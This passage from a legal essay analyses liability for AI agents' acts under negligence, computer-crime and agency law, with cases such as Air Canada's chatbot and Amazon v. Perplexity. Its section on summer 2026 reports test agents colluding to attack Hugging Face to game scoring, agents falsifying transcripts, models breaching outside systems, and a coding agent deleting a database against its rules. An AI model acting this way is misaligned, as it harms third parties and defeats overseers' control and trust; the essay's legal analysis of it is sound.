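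Whether any human was careless is a question of fact that a court would have to decide case by case. Herbosch thinks lawyers give up on it too early. Many scholars assume that AI is too unpredictable for existing liability law to handle, an attitude Herbosch calls technological exceptionalism. Herbosch argues that AI systems are mostly like other products, and that courts have dealt with similar difficulties before.

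One of these difficulties is proving causation. If a model's inner workings are obscure, a victim may struggle to show that a particular failure by the developer led to the harm. Herbosch compares this with medical malpractice, where courts still decide cases even though a patient might have recovered badly with good treatment. Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, the legal category for an item that leaves the factory faulty. Herbosch finds that AI is distinctive mainly where systems are very complex or where much of the benefit goes to others, and recommends "targeted refinements" for these cases rather than a new branch of law.

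Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system from those who do not. The driver of a self-driving car has chosen to use it, while a hospital patient may not know that an AI is involved in their treatment. The voters who received the wrong polling date resemble the patient, because they had no say in how the party wrote its texts.

Herbosch's argument makes the gap look much smaller but doesn't close it. Ordinary negligence law leaves some victims without compensation even when no AI is involved, as when a driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a pedestrian. Lawyers seldom call that a responsibility gap. Such cases matter more with AI agents because one agent can repeat the same faultless mistake thousands of times, and the victim may not be able to tell a faultless mistake from a careless one.

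### The intrusions of summer 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking ability. It had reduced the usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the open internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Two staff members of the AI safety evaluator METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the incident. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

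The investigators found that the agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. OpenAI said that METR's figure for the attack was accurate (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

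Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no tampering with its public models, according to The Record. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, which is different from accepting legal liability. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and the repairs.

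The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own test records. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a "misconfiguration" had left test environments connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no access. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September, when *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

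The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating these events, and one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, as the same kind of failure. They had different causes, and all happened during tests rather than in ordinary commercial use. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) also describes the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as differing in seriousness, and attributes Anthropic's to human error.

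It is hard to argue that nobody was careless in these cases. Somebody at Anthropic, or at a company working for it, set up the test environments wrongly. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents on 27 June, before the attack. On-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A jury might find that decision reasonable given what the staff knew at the time, but Hugging Face could at least argue that it was careless.

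Each incident also makes the next one harder to excuse. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed in Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), argues that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. That seems right for negligence, because a careful company guards against risks it has reason to know about. Every developer of such models now knows that agents can leave a test environment.

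A negligence claim would still face an obstacle unrelated to AI. American and English courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. The cost of staff time spent investigating a break-in may count as purely financial loss.

### Crimes that require intent

The argument is much stronger in criminal law. A central offence under the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The Department of Justice tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

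Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the published accounts of the OpenAI incident "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Under *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*, a 1909 US Supreme Court decision, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits while doing the company's work, and the employee's intent counts as the company's. If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face to improve their scores on a company test, prosecutors could have attributed their intent to OpenAI. Because the intruders were AI agents, prosecutors would have to find that intent in a human being, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone.

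Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not rely on a charge under the current CFAA.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made a related point in early August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off the site. The Ninth Circuit rejected that order. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, a person, not the agent, "accesses" a computer under the CFAA. Mike Masnick adds in the article that the hard part is working out which person. The ruling makes it difficult to argue that an AI agent committed the offence and that its owner answers for it. A prosecutor has to show that some human or company accessed the computer intentionally.

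Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, make the best case for the other side. One part of the CFAA applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it might be reckless to run a model built to exploit software flaws with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. They also point to an executive order of June 2026 that directed the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases involving AI.

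Recklessness in this provision relates to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and that intent is hard to find in the OpenAI case. The executive order changes which cases prosecutors pursue first, but it cannot remove an element of the crime. Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only over a violation of the statute, so a civil claim faces the same problem.

Cohen and colleagues rely on two earlier cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had damaged a car's system. Both cases show that a person can access a computer through software that runs by itself, and need not have wanted the damage. But Morris released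 a program designed to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant its update to reach its customers' cars, whereas OpenAI had tried, without much success, to contain its agents.

Repeated incidents might establish the missing knowledge. Johnson quotes Kajunju as saying that a company that keeps running such tests can hardly claim that the next intrusion is not "at a minimum knowing". This argument works better for negligence than for a crime. A construction company that puts up enough tall buildings can be almost certain that a worker will eventually die on one of them, but it does not knowingly kill anyone by continuing to build. Prosecutors would probably need to show that a company expected a particular test to lead to a break-in and ran it anyway.

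A court might look for intent in the software itself. Daniel Gervais and John Nay favour defining intent by its function, without asking whether a machine has inner experiences. On a functional view, a system intends a result if it chooses its actions to produce that result and tries something else when they fail. The agents in METR's account would easily meet this test, since they divided up the work, shared what they learned and kept going for days. Ayres and Balkin deny that programs have intentions, but reach a similar result by letting the law ascribe intentions to them.

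Either approach could be acceptable where the company only has to pay compensation. Both are harder to defend in criminal law, because a conviction also condemns the company. A company could be convicted because of its software's "intent" even though everyone in it had tried to obey the law. The idea has some precedent, since a company can already be convicted for a disobedient employee's crime. Diamantis would let prosecutors apply the rules on employees to software. But courts normally read criminal statutes narrowly, and a change of this size is better left to a legislature.

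English law has the same gap. The basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the accused intended to secure access to a program or data and knew that the access was unauthorised.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that an AI agent might do something for which a human could be prosecuted, yet nobody would be liable under existing law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the remark from Bloomberg. Weil is right about crimes that require intent when no human had that intent. His warning applies to civil claims only if the victim also cannot prove that anyone was careless. Anyone who deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a crime is still liable. Criminal law has long treated a person who sends a small child to steal as the thief, and the same principle applies to a person who uses software.

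Members of Congress have proposed filling this gap by holding developers responsible. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, and a draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold them responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

### Answers to "the AI did it"

California bars one version of the no-wrongdoer argument. Under AB 316, the statute Yao mentions, a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, and it covers everyone in the chain from the model developer to the user.

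The section still lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and offer evidence that someone else was more at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new duty. An analysis for the California Legislature starts from the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and the victim still has to prove that lack of care.

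AB 316 therefore defeats only part of the argument. A vendor may no longer tell a California court that it isn't liable because its assistant chose the date by itself, but it may still argue that it tested the assistant properly and that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. If the court accepts this and no strict liability rule applies, the victim loses, as they would have before the statute. The statute's main effect is to keep the dispute on what the people did.

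The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has moved in the same direction without a new law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected to describing AI agents as if they were people. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson wants to use existing product liability and consumer protection law before asking for new laws. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, considers the speech the Trump administration's clearest statement so far on who answers for autonomous agents.

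Lina Khan, who led the agency under President Biden and disagrees with Ferguson about much else, has also called for enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). Five days after Ferguson's speech, an agency spokesperson confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reported. Zweifel-Keegan says the inquiry also covers METR.

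*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that no rule, statute or court decision supports Ferguson's remarks. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson took a narrower view of liability when he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the maker of a product with lawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law.

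The comparison with a tool is a sound answer to "the AI did it", but Ferguson also said that when companies claimed to have lost control of a system, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. That does not describe the Hugging Face attack well, since METR found agents that joined in while recognising that the attack was outside their task. The records are not fully reliable either, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

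Brinsa more usefully distinguishes between what an agent is told and what it is able to do. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds. The agent broke the safety rules in its instructions, but it used a credential that someone had left within its reach, and the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation. A court that looks at access as well as instructions can examine human decisions even when the agent has disobeyed, such as where to store the credential and whether to require confirmation before a deletion.

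### The texts to 40,000 voters

Under existing rules, the party is not vicariously liable for the assistant's mistake, so its lawyers would mainly have to argue that no human was careless.

A court that followed Ayres and Balkin would compare the texts with what a careful campaign worker would have sent. That worker would have looked up the date, which any election office publishes, so the texts fall short of the standard. The court would attribute the failure to the party that used the assistant and perhaps also to the vendor that designed it. Under Lior's approach, the court would hold the party liable without making this comparison.

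The voters may not need either theory, because the claim that no human was careless looks weak. The polling date is one of the most important facts in a message asking people to vote, and language models are known to get facts wrong, so the vendor and the party would struggle to excuse having no check on it. In California, AB 316 would stop both organisations from arguing in their defence that the assistant acted autonomously, though each could still argue that the other was more at fault. The volunteer could argue much more convincingly that they were careful.

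The harder problem for the voters is the kind of harm they suffered. A lost vote is not a bodily injury, damage to property or a financial loss. English judges allowed a voter to sue over a lost vote in *Ashby v White* (1703), but he was suing officials who had refused to accept it. A careless text from a political party is very different, so the voters could lose even if a human volunteer had typed every message.

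A prosecution would fail on intent. Minnesota, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly deceive someone about the time of an election in order to stop them voting. Nobody in the invented case knew the date was wrong when the texts went out, and everyone wanted the recipients to vote. The position would change if someone at the party noticed the mistake after the first thousand messages, saw that the texts were going to the other side's supporters, and let the assistant carry on.

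## Whose words, contracts and acts they are

When a delivery driver injures a cyclist, the law may make the shop pay even though its owner wasn't driving. Contracts raise a different question, which doesn't depend on anyone having done something wrong. If an assistant orders 100 chairs for an office, has the office bought them? If so, the office owes the price and can insist on delivery, as if its manager had signed the order.

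Whose act it is depends on authority, the power to act for a principal so that the act counts as the principal's own. Authority differs from the scope of employment. A shop is liable when its driver runs a red light and crashes, even though it never authorised the driver to run the light. A homeowner is not usually liable for an estate agent's driving, because the estate agent is an independent contractor. But if the homeowner lets the estate agent sign the sale contract, the homeowner is bound by it.

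### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

A legal agent has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has told or shown them, that the principal wants it done. The principal need not spell out every step. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who wants a document delivered by ten the next morning for no more than $100. The post office charges $75 and a courier $95. A legal agent who picks the courier because the post has been unreliable is using implied authority, which is part of actual authority. A legal agent who spends $150 has exceeded their actual authority and would have to pay the extra $50.

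Apparent authority is the power to bind a principal that arises because the principal led others to believe the agent had it. The belief must be reasonable and must come from something the principal said or did, since otherwise any fraudster could create authority by lying. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director acted as managing director of a property company, although the board had never appointed him to that post. He hired architects, and the company refused to pay them. The English Court of Appeal held that the company owed the fee because the board had known what he was doing and let him continue.

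Ratification means accepting an unauthorised act afterwards, so that it counts as authorised. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), a managing director accepted an offer for company property without authority. The buyer tried to withdraw, the board then approved the acceptance, and the English Court of Appeal held the buyer to the deal. A principal who ratifies must know the important facts and accept the whole transaction or none of it.

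Desai and Riedl cite a news report about a businessman whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes, which is how a principal would ratify a human assistant's mistake. Sebastian Heyneman's AI agent committed him to the $31,000 sponsorship in Davos, but he paid only a fraction of that sum, which looks more like a compromise than a ratification. People can ratify wrongs as well as contracts, and ratification is one of the few ways American unions can become liable in labour disputes.

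### Contracts that no human has read

Software cannot hold authority in this sense, because it cannot be a legal agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, sets separate rules for automated deals. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. The official comments treat the program as a tool of the person who uses it, despite the name. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person, such as a shopper at an online checkout.

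No human decides on the particular deal, so the Act relies on an earlier human decision. In the comments' example, a business programs a computer to order goods when its stock records meet certain conditions. The order is the business's own act because the business set the computer up to place it. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also upholds contracts made through electronic agents, if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

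That condition is harder to apply to an AI agent. The stock program's owner set the rules for when it buys, whereas Heyneman asked for a talk or some meetings and set no rule about sponsorships. The 1999 Act's drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

A court could hold that anyone who starts an agent capable of making commitments is bound by whatever it agrees to. That would be simple for sellers, who cannot see the user's instructions. Alternatively, the court could borrow the test for apparent authority and ask whether the user's conduct led the seller to think the agent could commit the sum involved. This seems fairer, because it protects sellers who relied on the user's conduct but not those who should have suspected that the deal was too good.

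The Act's rule about mistakes protects people from the other side's software. Someone who types 1,000 pizzas instead of one on a website that offers no chance to correct the order can cancel it if they act promptly. Desai and Riedl mention a fear that a person's own AI agent might order a thousand pizzas. The rule does not clearly cover that case, because the person made no error in dealing with the shop.

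In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. A mistake about terms generally cancels a contract only if the other side knew of it. Since programs know nothing, the majority looked at what the programmer had known and upheld the trades. The program in that case always gave the same output for the same input, so its rules showed what the programmer had intended. The builder of an AI agent has not written the rules that determine which prices the agent accepts, so a judge would learn much less from the builder's state of mind.

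### False answers from chatbots and search engines

Courts have also had to decide whether information given by a company's software counts as the company's own statement. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website answered that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to another page of the site, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

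Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a "remarkable submission" because it treated part of the airline's own website as a separate legal entity. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

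The tribunal held the airline directly liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. It did not enforce a contract at the lower fare, although Riedl and Desai describe the chatbot as having "authorized a lower airfare". The decision does not bind other courts, but they could easily adopt its reasoning.

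The Munich Regional Court had a harder case, because Google's AI Overviews summarise other people's websites. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams and shady business practices, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026) reported that the court issued a preliminary injunction on 28 May 2026 forbidding Google to repeat the claims. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000.

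Search engines are partly protected from liability for their results because they point to outside websites. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains why the judges denied Google that protection for its AI summaries. The summaries used new wording, some of their claims appeared in no source, and treating them as search results would have left the victims without a remedy. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves. The court replied that summaries would be pointless if people had to check them all, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*.

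Security Management (2026) reported that the court also held that the summaries have no free-speech protection because an algorithm produced them. This is consistent with treating the summaries as Google's own words for defamation if Google is responsible because it chose to publish them, whether or not anybody at Google believed them. Google announced an appeal. German courts can order someone to stop repeating a false claim without finding fault, so the injunction does not settle whether Google would owe damages.

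The Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a claim based on a chatbot's promise. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist, according to Sixth Tone. When Liang objected, the chatbot generated an offer of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information was wrong, and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

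The court dismissed the case on 29 December 2025, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). It held that an AI system is not a legal subject and cannot make a binding expression of intent, and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make one on its behalf. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* (2026). Gowling WLG adds that Chinese courts hold generative AI providers liable only if they were at fault.

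The result is sensible, but the lack of authorisation is a better reason for it than the chatbot's lack of intent. An airline's booking page has no intentions either, yet the tickets it sells are binding because the airline set it up to sell them. Air Canada had likewise put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its services. But nothing in the reports suggests that Liang's provider had offered to pay users for errors, and few people would think a company had decided to do so because its chatbot made such an offer during an argument.

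### Amazon v. Perplexity

Air Canada and Google each published the false information on their own service. It is less clear whose act it is when software on a user's computer follows instructions from a company's servers. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can enter a user's Amazon account, look for products and start a purchase.

Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the Assistant, and sued in November 2025 under the federal hacking statute, the CFAA, and a similar California statute. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past the technical barriers, according to Mondaq (2026). Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's advertising.

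On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to Yona (2026), in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, she reasoned that Perplexity had the customers' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's. She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company had broken the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the accounts' owners had consented. The order against Perplexity never took effect, because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*).

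At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, Stockopedia reported.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the court understood the technology:

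1. The browser on the user's computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as where to go next.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser.

On this account, Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court then considered whether Perplexity was using the Assistant as its own tool to enter Amazon's computers. It held that "the user" accesses them with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not be the one accessing them, because it is a tool and not a person.

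The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, even though Amazon's claim was civil. The judges worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". Because they were ruling on a preliminary order, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two statutes.

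Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the ruling had created "profound uncertainty" about when operators answer for their agents, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

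Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity in it of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that the Assistant works differently from the court's description, the August ruling may do little to help Perplexity. Constantin adds that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

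### What the ruling means for users

If the user is the one who enters Amazon's site, the user may also be the one who breaks Amazon's rules. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. HaystackID reports that Mike Masnick of Techdirt warned that the toolmaker escapes liability while the person who sent the tool bears the risk. He compared what might follow to the recording industry's past lawsuits against its own customers.

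In September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Suing over one shopping trip would hardly be worth the money for Amazon, so users probably have more reason to fear losing their accounts. Still, the notice addressed the customer, who may never have read the conditions and cannot change how Muse works.

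Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, worries that if every website can use its terms to keep agents out, people could accidentally incur serious liability during ordinary browsing. But he also notes that Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and he thinks website operators need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors.

Goldman also worries that the ruling gives courts reason to examine exactly what a provider does to help its users, and that at some "undefined and currently invisible line" the provider will become the one who acts. Goldman compares two older cases. In 2008 a court held that Cablevision's customers, who pressed the button on a remote video recorder, made the copies of programmes, even though Cablevision owned the machines. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce seats.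 As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software but RMG continued to help, for instance by relaying their requests through many internet addresses to avoid being blocked. A line between Cablevision and RMG would reconcile the cases, but Goldman expects inconsistent results and high legal costs until courts draw it.

The digital rights group EFF points out that, in the Perplexity ruling, sending instructions to the Assistant did not give Perplexity enough control to count as access. A direct connection between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's might have changed the result, and Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such connections. But JOLT Digest (2026) observes that AI agents are moving onto their providers' servers, where this defence would be much weaker.

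A test based on location is a poor guide to responsibility in general, though it is easy to apply and may suit a statute against breaking into computers. Two AI agents could run on the same model and make the same purchase, one from a laptop and the other from a data centre, and the user might not notice any difference. In both cases the user chose the goal and the provider's system determined the steps.

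### Building authority and loyalty into software

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, and do not want courts to apply it directly to AI agents. One tool is the application programming interface (API), the fixed set of requests one program will accept from another. A shop's API could refuse any order for more than 50 pizzas, and a bank's could require the customer's approval for payments over $100. The law can make a human agent repay an overspend, whereas an API can stop the payment. Desai and Riedl consider such controls arguably stronger than legal discipline.

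This works well for limits that somebody has thought of and can express as a rule. Implied authority is harder to program because it depends on what a sensible person would do in the circumstances. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. A $100 limit would not have prevented that, and a strict limit on the price of eggs would leave the user without eggs if bird flu raised prices everywhere. The intrusions of summer 2026 showed that a technical barrier restrains an agent only if someone has set it up properly.

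Engineers rely on alignment training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, to handle limits that nobody has written down. Developers usually aim for models that are helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that this list leaves out loyalty. Suppose a human agent is given $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has broken the duty of loyalty even if the principal is happy with the widgets. The company that supplies an AI agent can profit in a similar way, like the supplier of the shopping agent that bought the more expensive item. Users may find it hard to detect influence that a developer has hidden in the model.

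Riedl and Desai also argue that AI agents should disclose whom they act for, because outsiders need to know whom they are dealing with and whom to hold liable. Amazon similarly complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. In their later article, Desai and Riedl add that agents should explain what they are about to do, so that users can step in beforehand.

These proposals would prevent many bad purchases, but they do less to protect third parties. Loyalty protects the principal, and an agent loyal to a political party can still send voters false information. The limits and explanations Desai and Riedl propose would make such errors less likely, but when one happens, a court still needs a rule for deciding whose statement it was.

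### The party's name on the texts

The state party's name on the texts in the invented case proves little by itself, because anyone can type a name into a message. It matters more that the party licensed the assistant, loaded the voters' phone numbers and let volunteers send messages in its name. Albert Arillotta, by contrast, had only a company email address and was making a large purchase. Telling supporters when to vote is ordinary for a party, and voters who received such a text would reasonably believe it came from the party.

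A court could find that the volunteer had apparent authority to send messages for the party. It would be simpler to follow *Moffatt* and treat the messages as the party's own words, since the volunteer wrote none of them. The Munich court's reasoning also supports this, because the party offered the messages to voters as its own information.

Apparent authority does not apply to the others. The candidate had told voters nothing about the assistant, though the result would be different if the candidate had asked supporters to follow the party's texts. The names of the vendor and the model developer did not appear, so voters had no beliefs about them. Perplexity's argument might suggest that the volunteer, as the user, sent the texts. But the Ninth Circuit was interpreting "access" in a computer-crime statute, and its reasoning would not fit an assistant that sends messages from the vendor's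 servers.

The voters would not win any money just by showing that the words were the party's. They made no contract with the party, so they cannot rely on the rules on electronic agents. Under §7.08 of the Restatement, a principal can be liable for false statements that a legal agent makes with apparent authority, even if the agent is not an employee. But the statement must still amount to a tort. Damages for negligent misrepresentation mainly cover financial loss, so a voter who took a taxi to a closed polling station might recover the fare, but not the value of the vote.

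The party would ratify the texts only if it knew the date was wrong and adopted them anyway. A party official who boasted about reaching 40,000 voters before anyone had noticed the mistake would not have ratified the texts. If the official learned of the mistake while the polls were still open and chose not to send a correction, a court might find ratification, and that choice would also be careless in itself.

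## Parties, campaigns, unions and sales networks

Political campaigns depend on people they do not employ and often did not choose. Supporters collect leaflets and knock on doors, and the candidate may never meet most of them. Unions, protest movements and companies that sell through independent dealers also rely on outsiders for much of their work.

Judges and legislators have set very different rules for these organisations. An English candidate can lose a seat because a campaign worker disobeyed orders and cheated. An American union sued in federal court over a labour dispute is generally not liable for its members' wrongs unless it took part in, authorised or later approved them.

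### Candidates and their campaign workers

In May 2014 Lutfur Rahman won re-election as mayor of Tower Hamlets, a London borough, by 37,395 votes to 34,143. Four voters challenged the result in an election court. The court found most of their allegations proved and declared the election void, according to New Law Journal's *Elections* (2015). In *Erlam & Ors v Rahman & Anor*, the judge, Mawrey (2015), explained why English candidates answer for so many other people.

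Under section 159 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, a winning candidate loses the seat if the court reports the candidate guilty of a "corrupt or illegal practice", either personally or through agents. These practices are specific offences, such as bribery, paying canvassers or voting in someone else's name. Every candidate must appoint an official election agent, but the word "agents" in section 159 covers many more people. It includes anyone who canvasses or does similar work for the candidate, if the candidate or the candidate's authorised agents know about it. Members of a party's campaign team normally count, even if the candidate does not know who they are, but members of the public who merely support the candidate do not.

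The candidate answers for what these agents do, even without knowing about it and even after forbidding it. Mawrey quotes an 1874 judgment in which the court reasoned that under the ordinary law of agency "it would be almost impossible to prevent corruption". A 1906 judgment added that candidates should not keep a benefit that their agents' illegal acts helped to win.

Benefit cannot be the whole explanation, because challengers do not have to show that the offence changed the result. In Mawrey's example, a member of Parliament with a majority of 20,000 forfeits the seat for arranging a single bogus vote. The need to prevent corruption explains this better. If candidates could keep their seats by staying ignorant, they would have little reason to ask what their teams were doing.

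The challengers must prove the offences beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. For some offences by agents, including undue influence on voters, the candidate also has a defence, but must prove all of the following:

- The candidate and the official election agent committed no offence, and the agents who did were acting against orders.
- The candidate and the official election agent took all reasonable steps to prevent offences.
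- The offences were trivial and limited.
- The campaign was otherwise free of corrupt and illegal practices.

A single forged postal vote by another member of the team would defeat this defence.

Candidates can also lose the right to hold elected office, for five years after a corrupt practice and three after an illegal one. Mawrey says this ban applies whether candidates are guilty personally or through their agents. In a later judgment, quoted in 11KBW's *Local Government Election Court*, the judges mention only personal guilt when describing automatic disqualification. The difference did not affect Rahman, because the election court had found him guilty both personally and through his agents (Lloyd Jones, 2017).

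Under a separate rule, an election is void if corruption in a candidate's favour was so widespread that it may reasonably be supposed to have affected the result, even if nobody can connect the candidate's team with it. The candidate cannot stand in the repeat election but is not subject to the longer ban.

Indian law gives more weight to consent. Under section 100 of the Representation of the People Act 1951, an election is void if the winner or the winner's election agent committed a corrupt practice, or if anyone else did so with the consent of either. If some other agent acted without that consent, the challenger must also prove that the offence materially affected the result. An English candidate who wins by a landslide can therefore lose the seat because a volunteer secretly cheated, but an Indian candidate probably would not.

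### A branch chairman and his colleague's tweet

Three days before the British general election of May 2015, somebody used the Twitter account of the Bristol branch of the UK Independence Party (UKIP) to post a photograph of a Labour politician with two men. The tweet described the men as suspended taxi drivers involved in child grooming. One of them was Zahir Monir, a Labour supporter who did not have a driving licence, and the accusation was false.

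John Langley, the branch's vice-chairman, wrote the tweet, but Monir sued the chairman, Steve Wood, who had not seen it before it went out. Wood thought this unjust because, he said, everyone in the branch was a volunteer and he could not have sacked any of them.

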